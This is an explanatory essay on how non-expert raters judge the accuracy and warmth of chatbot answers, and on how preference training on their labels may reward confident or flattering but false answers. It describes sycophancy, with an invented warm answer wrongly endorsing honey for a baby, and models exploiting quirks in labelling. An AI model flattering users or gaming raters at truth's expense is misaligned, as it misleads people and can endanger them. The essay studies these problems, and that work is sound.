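# How non-experts judge accuracy and warmth in chatbot answers, and what training on their preferences does

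## What do people judge when they rate a chatbot's answer?

The companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude shape their behaviour partly with human ratings. People read answers and record which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to give more answers like those. Many of these people are lay raters, meaning that they have no expertise in the subject of the answer they are rating.

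In an invented example, a parent asks a chatbot, "Can I give my eight-month-old honey for a cough?", and a rater has to choose between two answers. One is plain: "No. Honey can cause infant botulism in babies under one." The other is warm but wrong: "What a thoughtful parent you are! Nights with a coughing baby are exhausting, and your instinct about honey is spot on. A small spoonful before bed will soothe that little throat."

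The plain answer is correct and the warm one is dangerous. In *Foods to avoid giving babies and young children*, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) advises parents not to give honey to a child until they are over one year old, because it occasionally contains bacteria that produce toxins in a baby's intestines. This can cause infant botulism, which is very serious. The error is easy to miss because the NHS does list hot lemon and honey, in *Cough*, among the things older children and adults can try, though it notes that the evidence is limited. A rater who half remembers this advice will find the warm answer familiar, and its wording gives no sign of the error.

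### Who does the rating

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI. OpenAI screened candidates on how well they spotted sensitive material, how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, how they handled delicate requests, and which topics and groups they felt able to judge. The screening did not test knowledge of subjects such as medicine. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 17 had a bachelor's or master's degree, but the contractors were still lay raters for much of the material, and they mostly judged answers to questions that somebody else had asked.

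For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) chat with a model about whatever they liked and pick the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. Anthropic chose its regular workers largely by how well they wrote, guessing that people who hold interesting conversations also judge well. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts much. The workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, though broken links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

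Later projects have set stricter requirements for some raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared answers. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software. The project encouraged all annotators to search the web and forbade them to use language models. However, 46% of the roughly 40,000 comparisons were on general topics, where the entry requirements were lower, so non-experts still rated answers alongside experts.

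Academic researchers recruit ordinary people too. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), they paid participants £9 an hour to describe what they wanted from a chatbot, then talk to chatbots and rate the replies. This allows a comparison between what people say they value and what they rate highly in conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The researchers told the models to keep replies under 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

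Chatbot Arena is a public website where unpaid visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. By 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This supports trusting the crowd's judgement, but voters could still choose wrongly on the few questions where the better-sounding answer is false.

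Finally, users of commercial chatbots can rate an answer by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside it. The parent in the example would be one of these users, and is the only rater described so far whose own baby could be affected by the answer. But a parent who presses the button right after reading does so before anyone has given the baby anything, so the rating can't reflect how the baby responded.

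### What the task asks of them

The simplest task is to score an answer. In Ouyang's study, contractors rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same question from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. OpenAI used these choices, rather than the scores or yes-or-no answers, to train a system to rate answers in the contractors' place.

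Choices between two answers are more stable over time than scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters there can choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. So what raters have come to expect partly affects whether they judge an answer good enough, but mostly doesn't affect which answer they prefer. Stable choices can still be wrong, because a crowd could consistently prefer an incorrect answer.

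Forced choices also have a drawback, because raters may have to pick an answer even when they can't judge the facts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, let annotators call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but did not let them declare a tie. This was meant to prevent noncommittal ratings and make annotators look closely at small differences. But a rater who can't tell whether honey is safe for a baby has to choose on some other basis, probably how the answer reads, unless they skip the task (as some annotators did) or look the matter up.

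Scoring each quality separately may only partly solve this problem. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the series, has five scores, each from 0 to 4: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In principle, a rater can give the warm answer full marks for coherence and zero for correctness. But none of the five scores measures friendliness, so if a pleasant tone affects raters, the effect has to appear in the scores for other qualities. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a good impression of one trait raises the judgment of another.

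Agreement among raters doesn't show that they have the facts right either. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored answers, and their initial agreement on correctness was 0.472 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). It was 0.793 in the final dataset, partly because *HelpSteer2* excluded answers on which annotators disagreed widely. Wang and colleagues filtered their comparison data in a similar way, keeping the three verdicts on each pair that were closest to each other. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it can also remove a correct verdict. If three of four raters preferred the warm answer about honey and the fourth rated it differently because only she had heard of infant botulism, the filter would discard her verdict.

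Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang's contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. A rater who knew about botulism would presumably mark the warm answer down under either rule, since advice that poisons a baby isn't helpful. But a rater who didn't know would be judging little more than whether the answer looked helpful.

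Asking raters to explain their choices is only partly helpful. Annotators for both NVIDIA comparison datasets had to justify their choices in writing, in the 2025 set with a sentence or two, but people report only the reasons they are aware of and willing to share. A rater won over by an answer's tone would probably write that the answer was more helpful, and believe it. Such explanations might reveal an open preference for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth), but they are a poor way to detect a halo effect.

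### Warmth, competence and accuracy

Social psychology's standard terms for first impressions are warmth and competence. They are the two dimensions of the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002 to explain how people see social groups and one another. Warmth is whether a stranger seems to intend help or harm, and competence is how able the stranger seems to act on that intent. A chatbot's answer is warm to the degree that it leads the reader to infer friendly intent, whether or not any intent exists.

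Competence differs from accuracy, which is whether the answer's claims are true when judged against an independent standard, in this case the medical evidence on infant botulism. A skilled swindler can be competent and still make false claims, while a muddled neighbour may be right about honey. Raters can report only perceived accuracy, which is how accurate they believe the answer to be.

Studies often group four different things under the name "warmth", and the honey answer contains all of them. The exclamation mark and the phrase "little throat" give it a friendly tone. The remark about exhausting nights is empathy, because it responds to what the parent may be feeling. "What a thoughtful parent you are" is flattery, and telling the parent that their instinct about honey is spot on is agreement.

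Only the agreement makes a claim about honey. A writer could drop it and keep the rest: "You're clearly a thoughtful parent, and these nights are exhausting, but please hold off on honey until after the first birthday, because it can cause infant botulism." That answer is warm and correct. A curt "Yes, one teaspoon" is agreeable and wrong without being warm. An experiment that compared the two original answers would vary all four ingredients and correctness at once, so nobody could tell from the votes which of them had influenced the raters.

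### Answers that experience cannot check

Mistakes in many chatbot answers don't come to light even after people act on them. Economists would call these answers credence goods, meaning goods whose quality the buyer has to take on trust, even after using them. A patient whose surgeon has removed an appendix, for example, feels well afterwards whether or not the operation was necessary, and finding out would take expert knowledge that the patient doesn't have. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to an existing distinction between qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, like the colour of a coat, and qualities that the buyer discovers in use, like the taste of tinned fish.

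The honey answer is like this. According to the California Department of Public Health's *When to Avoid Honey*, not every jar contains the spores that cause botulism, and its specialists don't usually consider a single exposure risky. Most coughs clear up by themselves within three to four weeks. So a parent who follows the wrong advice will usually see the cough go away and the baby stay well, and may conclude that the advice was good. Untreated infant botulism can lead to paralysis and death, but most parents who follow the advice won't learn of the danger from experience.

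Some answers are easier to judge. Readers know at once whether a joke is funny, and a piece of code may fail the first time it runs. Nearly half of the requests that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT (45.6%) asked for generated text such as stories and advertisements, while 12.4% were open questions such as "who built the Statue of Liberty?" But advice on health, law or money is often hard to judge, as in the appendix example. The honey question is an easy case because anyone who thinks to search can find a reliable answer in a minute.

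### From ratings to training

Preference training uses these judgments to change a chatbot. It usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate example answers. Raters then compare answers, and each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which answer somebody preferred. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any given answer. (The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the raters as human experts, which overstates their expertise.) In the last stage, the chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and is the best-known form of preference training. For InstructGPT,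 the last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and competitive programming, developers can reward correct answers directly instead of relying on human ratings. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that human feedback remains important where answers are hard to verify. Lay raters are also most likely to be guessing in those cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that high marks from the same pool of labellers whose judgments trained a model show only that it has learned to satisfy them, and that training pushes models to exploit quirks in the labelling process.

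The warm answer about honey will change how a chatbot behaves only if three things happen. First, lay raters have to miss the error. If most of them know about botulism or look it up, the tone hardly matters. Second, warmth has to influence their choices. If it didn't, and nothing else favoured the wrong answer, raters who missed the error would choose more or less at random, which would make the labels noisier without biasing them towards pleasant falsehoods. Third, training has to amplify any bias in the labels, rather than let it be outweighed by the many comparisons that involve no falsehood. Each condition needs its own evidence, so a finding that people like warm answers, for instance, is relevant only to the second.

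## How well can non-experts tell a correct answer from a wrong one?

Researchers have tested how well lay people spot errors in answers to medical, exam, trivia and everyday how-to questions, and participants did poorly in every case. Most of the tests used models that are now old, and each test has flaws, some serious.

### Two rates instead of one

Two numbers are needed to measure how well raters tell correct answers from wrong ones: the detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers they recognise as wrong, and the share of correct answers they wrongly reject. Neither means much alone, because a rater who rejects everything detects every error.

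Suppose four imaginary raters judge the same 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong:

| Rater | Answers accepted | Detection rate | Correct answers wrongly rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject | 80 | 100% (20 of 20) | 0% (0 of 80) | 100 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 80 | 20% (4 of 20) | 20% (16 of 80) | 68 |
| Rejects half at random | 50 | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% (40 of 80) | 50 |
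| Accepts everything | 100 | 0% (0 of 20) | 0% (0 of 80) | 80 |

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. A rater who knows the subject accepts the 80 correct answers, and a rater who rejects a random fifth also accepts 80. A survey of how much people trust chatbots would find no difference between them, although only the first can tell correct answers from wrong ones. The difference appears in the gap between the percentage of correct answers a rater accepts and the percentage of wrong answers they accept, which is 100 points for the first rater and, on average, zero for the second.

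The number of right verdicts can also be misleading. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a rater who accepts them all without reading gets 80 verdicts right. A rater who catches 60% of the errors but wrongly rejects 30% of the correct answers gets only 68 right, despite having some skill. As chatbots improve, accepting every answer yields more right verdicts, so a high score is weaker evidence that raters notice errors.

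### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate a second answer to each. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the researchers scored 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

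These lay raters called 95% of the AI answers that physicians had approved valid, compared with 87% of the AI answers that physicians had doubted and 81% of the doctors' answers. The gap between the two groups of AI answers was only eight points. Trust followed the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. When the researchers asked people to imagine being the patient, they were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of advice.

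In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. Identifying the author is a different ability from judging accuracy, although the guessing result is often the headline. A reader could fail to recognise an AI's prose and still notice that its advice is bad.

Lay raters barely registered a difference that seemed important to the physicians, but this does not mean that they miss 87% of errors. An answer that one physician marked "yes" and three marked "maybe" counted as low accuracy, so some of the answers in that group were doubtful rather than wrong, and accepting them may have been reasonable. The physicians who set the accuracy labels also knew that they were judging AI answers. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians judge the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which were which. These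 six found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source marked the AI answers down. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label.

Surprisingly, the doctors came last. Lay raters found the AI answers easier to understand, giving the high-accuracy ones 4.58 out of 5 and the low-accuracy ones 4.48, against 3.97 for the doctors' answers. Yet the three groups of answers didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment or score on a standard readability formula. This may be partly because the doctors wrote in a hurry. One doctor's reply, about taping fingers for American football, misspells "circulation" as "circulaiton" and leaves a bracket unclosed. The AI answers read smoothly whether or not they were accurate, so raters couldn't use smoothness to tell which ones were accurate.

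One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. This sounds measured, and a reader who had never heard of the condition would have no reason to object to it.

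GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models make far fewer such mistakes. Most participants were between 18 and 49, none had the condition they were reading about, and they couldn't ask follow-up questions. In these ways they differed from patients and were quite similar to the contractors who rate answers to other people's questions.

### How confident people are, and in what

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, which shows how sure they were in a way a yes-or-no verdict doesn't. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each judged answers to 40 questions after reading the model's explanations. Some saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw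 trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

The researchers measured how well people could tell correct answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. People scored 0.589 on answers from GPT-3.5, 0.602 on PaLM 2 and 0.592 on GPT-4o.

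These scores are lower than those for the models' own confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and researchers can use these to measure its confidence. The models' confidence had AUCs of 0.751, 0.746 and 0.781. Their internal probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed hardly any of it to readers.

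People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too optimistic. But that doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends on whether people were more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, not on how confident they were overall.

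In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was, apparently because the length itself reassured them. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

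People's own knowledge added little. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The models were right about 50% of the time overall, so people did tend to reject the weaker answers, even though they couldn't supply better ones. This matters because a rater only needs to suspect that an answer is wrong, without knowing the right one. The ability was modest, and people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic weren't clearly better at it (for GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest).

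### Assertive wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer than either of these studies to the working conditions of people who rate answers for a living. The researchers paid crowdworkers to look for specific kinds of error, including factual errors, in pairs of model outputs, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The outputs were product descriptions, replies to how-to questions and summaries of news articles. The researchers varied the tone with hidden instructions telling the models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. They then carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves.

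| Wording | Outputs in which crowdworkers reported factual errors | Outputs in which the researchers found factual errors | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the share of outputs that crowdworkers flagged by the share that contained errors. This gives the highest possible detection rate, because it assumes that every error they reported was real. If an eighth of the cautious outputs contained errors and crowdworkers flagged 7.1% of outputs, they caught at most 57% of the errors. For assertive outputs, the limit is 9%. Crowdworkers reported fewer than a third as many errors in assertive outputs as in cautious ones, even though assertive outputs contained about twice as many.

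These limits are approximate. The researchers checked fewer outputs than the crowdworkers did, and they knew what they were testing, so they may have looked harder at some outputs than at others. Hosking and colleagues call their own annotations useful rather than strictly unbiased. They also used the most common crowdworker verdict on each output, so the totals usually left out an error that only one person noticed. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers reported more errors in them than in the others.

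The obvious explanation is that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. This often makes sense with human speakers, many of whom hesitate when they are unsure, but a model instructed to sound authoritative will do so whether or not its answer is correct. Difficult vocabulary made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, although Hosking and colleagues had expected it to impress people in the same way.

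Another part of the study suggests that general impressions affect factual judgments. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that belonged to a different prompt, such as good instructions for the wrong task. The crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the task asked about each kind of error separately and told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have assumed that an output that was bad in one way was bad in others too, which is a halo effect in reverse.

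When other crowdworkers scored only overall quality, from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated, at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues note that raters might find an answer assertive because they think it is good, rather than the reverse. Quality scores also rose with length until the outputs became repetitive. Llama 2 and the other models in this study are several generations old, so the error rates are weak evidence about chatbots in 2026, but the crowdworkers' habits have less reason to have changed.

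### What a novice has to go on

Long before chatbots, philosophers asked how anyone could judge a claim in a field they don't understand. Plato has Socrates wonder whether a layman can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes up a harder version, in which two apparent experts disagree and a novice has to decide which to believe. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them, so they can't test the experts' judgment against their own the way scientists can test a colleague's.

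*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper in the debate, distinguishes two things a novice could do: try to settle the issue personally, or assess how reliable each speaker is. The first is unpromising because the novice, by definition, lacks the experts' training. Goldman therefore concentrates on the second, comparing the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

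Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- what people who are qualified to assess experts think of them, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Chatbots will explain any answer and respond to any objection at once. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge even in people, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without that knowledge. Steyvers's participants read such explanations from chatbots and learned almost nothing from them about which answers were wrong.

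The other four take more work. A user can ask a second chatbot, but agreement is evidence only if the second opinion is reasonably independent of the first, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Published test results are a form of credential, but they apply to a model as a whole and not to its answer about honey. A label can also serve as a credential. In another of Shekar's experiments, people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more if the researchers said that a doctor had written them. The developer's commercial interests are well known, but users can't identify wrong answers from them. A track record is useful where people can discover mistakes. Goldman's example is an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which anyone can check on the day, whereas most parents who give a baby honey never get such a test.

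People who rate answers for training are in a worse position than ordinary users. Both answers often come from the same model or, as on Chatbot Arena, from two models whose names the rater can't see, so credentials, interests and track records are identical or unknown and can't help the rater choose. Unless raters look the matter up, they have only the text and must try to settle the issue themselves, which Goldman and his successors thought novices were worst placed to do.

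### When lay raters do better

Lay raters are good at noticing some failures. In Hosking's study, crowdworkers scored outputs that belonged to a different question lower than the alternative more than 97% of the time. Spotting that mismatch takes attention but no expertise. A parent who has already heard about infant botulism also needs no expertise to judge an answer about giving honey to a baby. Poor results on professional exam questions shouldn't be generalized to everything people ask a chatbot.

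Using sources can help non-experts judge accuracy. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowdworkers' and experts' judgments of how true various statements were. The statements were not chatbot answers, but the task is similar. Workers made fewer errors on statements for which they tended to justify their verdict with text copied from a web page they had found. Finding a relevant passage may have led them to the right verdict, or some statements may have been easier both to look up and to judge. In three of the four batches of judgments, workers overrated the truth of statements more often than they underrated it.

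Hosking's crowdworkers were also allowed to search, and they still missed most of the factual errors. One reason may be that they were paid per pair of outputs, so researching a claim properly would have lowered their hourly earnings. They earned £0.60 a pair, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two outputs and checking both for seven kinds of error.

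Taking more time doesn't by itself make people more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people check factual claims with the help of retrieved text, a model's explanation, or both. The time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099). Among those who had only an explanation, slower judgments were less accurate (−0.539), possibly because harder claims took longer. People were also overconfident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1.

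The same researchers also showed people two conflicting explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This made people less likely to believe the model when it was wrong, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate than searching for evidence did. When explanations conflict, readers can tell that one must be wrong. Raters who compare two answers get the same warning if the answers disagree, as the two honey answers do. If both answers contain the same mistake, comparing them gives raters no reason to suspect it.

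Steyvers and colleagues also found that people were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure", and that they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when such phrases matched the model's real confidence. Part of the problem in the first experiment, then, was that the explanations sounded equally sure of every answer.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual raters. If each rater picks the correct answer of two 59% of the time, roughly what the AUC figures suggest, and raters err independently, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time and a majority of 101 about 97%. NVIDIA's comparison datasets keep three verdicts for each pair. This effect may be part of why Chatbot Arena's votes agree well with expert ratings. But the errors aren't independent when the same feature of an answer misleads most people, and adding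 raters then makes the result worse. If only 45% of raters would pick the correct answer to a particular question, a majority of 101 would be right about 16% of the time. Length and assertive wording can both cause such shared errors, because everyone who compares the two answers sees the same text.

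## Does a warm answer seem more competent?

Long explanations and assertive wording make people more confident in an answer without making them better judges of it. Warmth could do the same if it makes an answer seem more competent. The experiments that controlled most carefully for other differences suggest that it does, but only slightly. Studies that compared chatbots' medical answers with doctors' found much larger gaps in ratings, but the warmer answers in those studies were also longer and contained more information.

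### Halo or compensation

Social psychology offers two opposite predictions. A halo effect would make an answer that seems kind also seem capable. Under compensation, a trade-off that Charles Judd and colleagues described in 2005, people who seem very warm would seem less able, and people who seem very able would seem cold. Some familiar stereotypes fit this second pattern, such as the brilliant but rude surgeon.

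People don't always show compensation, the tendency to see a warmer person or group as less competent and a more competent one as less warm. In *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, Kraft-Todd, Reinero and colleagues (2017) review the earlier evidence and note that compensation is more likely when people judge groups than when they judge individuals. It also occurs when people compare two individuals or groups, seeing one as warm and the other as competent. This could affect preference labels, because a rater who reads a friendly answer beside a curt one might think the curt one is more expert.

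The same researchers tested which prediction holds for doctors. They recruited 1,377 Americans online and asked them to imagine being the patient in a short consultation. Each participant saw six photographs of a doctor, along with the same scripted conversation. In some participants' photographs, the doctor made eye contact, sat at the patient's level, touched the patient and looked concerned. In others, the same doctor looked away from the patient, kept a barrier between them and seemed unconcerned.

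On five-point scales, participants rated the empathic doctor as warmer than the unempathic one (3.73 against 2.28) and also as more competent (3.64 against 3.21). The difference in competence remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' mood, so a better mood doesn't fully explain it. Wearing a white coat, the traditional sign of medical expertise, made no significant difference to any rating.

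A halo effect, in which a good impression affects an unrelated rating, would produce this result, but participants may instead have been making a sensible judgment about a skill they could see. Dealing with patients is part of a doctor's job, and a doctor who won't look at a patient is arguably worse at it, which is partly why Kraft-Todd and colleagues predicted the result. The experiment also had no neutral doctor, so we can't tell whether warmth raised the competence rating or coldness lowered it.

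### Turning warmth and competence up and down

In one part of *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people talked to Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence separately to minimal, medium or maximal, making nine combinations. Participants had two exchanges with each combination and then rated it on scales from 1 to 7.

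The table shows how much each rating changed when one trait went from its lowest level to its highest, averaged over the levels of the other trait.

| Rating | Effect of more competence | Effect of more warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Usefulness | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Frustration | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Perceived competence | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Perceived warmth | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| Human-likeness | no significant effect | +1.3 |

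Warmth made the chatbot seem more competent, but by less than half a point. Greater competence also made it seem warmer, and this effect was about twice as large. Both results go against compensation, even though each participant encountered all nine versions in turn and could compare them.

Kadambi and colleagues found no interaction between warmth and competence in their effects on trust. Extra warmth raised trust by roughly the same amount whether or not the chatbot was competent. If the two effects simply add up, a very warm but incompetent chatbot would score about 1.7 points lower on trust than a cold but highly competent one.

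Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points and accounted for nearly all of warmth's benefit. Raising it from medium to maximal made no significant difference. Perhaps people dislike a cold chatbot more than they like an effusive one. If so, a developer would gain little trust by making an already friendly chatbot more effusive.

Warmth also had a smaller effect on perceived competence for chatbots than for doctors. In the chatbot experiment, perceived competence rose by about 0.14 points for every point of perceived warmth, compared with about 0.30 in the experiment with photographs. The comparison is rough because the scales and participants differed, but a gap in this direction makes sense because warmth is part of being a good doctor and has little to do with explaining the American Civil War.

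The result is seriously limited as evidence about accuracy, because participants could see the chatbot's incompetence. Its instructions described competence through traits such as intelligence, efficiency, skilfulness and confidence, and participants scored the least competent version about three points below the most competent. Readers often can't see a factual error. The warm answer about honey is fluent and confident, so a reader who didn't know about botulism would presumably rate it near the top of the competence scale. Participants rewarded the appearance of competence, and the researchers didn't measure whether the chatbot's statements were true.

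If two answers look equally competent, even a small preference for warmth could decide between them. This follows from adding the two effects, though Kadambi and colleagues didn't test it with hidden errors. Most of their participants were young (the average age across the whole study was 21), and with only 58 people, the experiment could have missed a modest interaction. In their discussion, they suggest that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human, but their test of that interaction wasn't significant (p = 0.154).

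Another 57 participants took part in a version that varied cognitive empathy, which means grasping what somebody else thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. More cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by about 0.8 points and trust by 0.5. More affective empathy had no significant effect on either. On this evidence, a chatbot wouldn't seem more competent for saying "I feel exhausted just reading this", but it might if it showed that it understood why the parent was asking.

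However, instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy barely changed how much of it participants perceived. Their ratings of its ability to take their perspective rose by 0.3 points between the lowest and highest levels, less than half the rise in perceived competence. The instruction may have changed something else about the replies, such as how directly they answered the question.

### When compliments look insincere

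Friendliness can also lower trust. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated flattery from agreement, which the honey answer combines. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot began with arguments on both sides and asked for the participant's opinion. Depending on the version, it then either kept presenting both sides or switched to supporting the participant's view. Some versions praised participants heavily, while others kept a neutral, professional tone.

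Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Switched to the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with users made the flattering chatbot seem less sincere but made the neutral one seem more sincere. Some participants who used the flattering, agreeable version called it disingenuous, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a participant whose neutral chatbot had come to agree with him thought it did so because he had been making good points, not because it was programmed to.

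The effect on trust is less certain than the effect on authenticity. Sun and Wang tested it indirectly, with a statistical model in which perceived authenticity influences trust. Through its effect on authenticity, combining compliments with a changing stance lowered trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise by 0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.01). But compliments also gave people a stronger sense of talking to someone, which was associated with higher trust, so they could raise trust as well as lower it.

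The two tones may have been too similar for a strong test. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81. The topic was also a matter of opinion, so the experiment didn't show whether people thought the chatbot's facts were right.

Participants who disliked the flattering chatbot doubted its sincerity more than its ability, so this isn't quite compensation. Warmth depends on the friendly intent a reader infers, so compliments that seem calculated may not come across as warm. Participants probably saw through the compliments more easily because they watched the chatbot change its position. The parent who asks about honey would see no such change, because the only answer they get agrees with them from the first line.

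### Chatbots and doctors

The best-known evidence that chatbots seem both kind and capable is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 195 questions that a verified physician had answered on Reddit's AskDocs forum and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals compared the two answers without knowing who had written them, and rated each for quality and empathy. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, according to Healio's *ChatGPT offers high-quality, empathetic responses to patient messages* (2023).

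The professionals rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The raters in this study weren't lay people, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of how the public reacts to chatbots. They had the training to notice bad medical advice and still preferred the chatbot, which suggests that many of its answers were good. Professionals don't always prefer the chatbot, though. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, doctors and other health workers asked about complex problems with medicines. Evaluators judged ChatGPT's information markedly worse than the physicians' and found factual errors in three to eight times as many of its answers.

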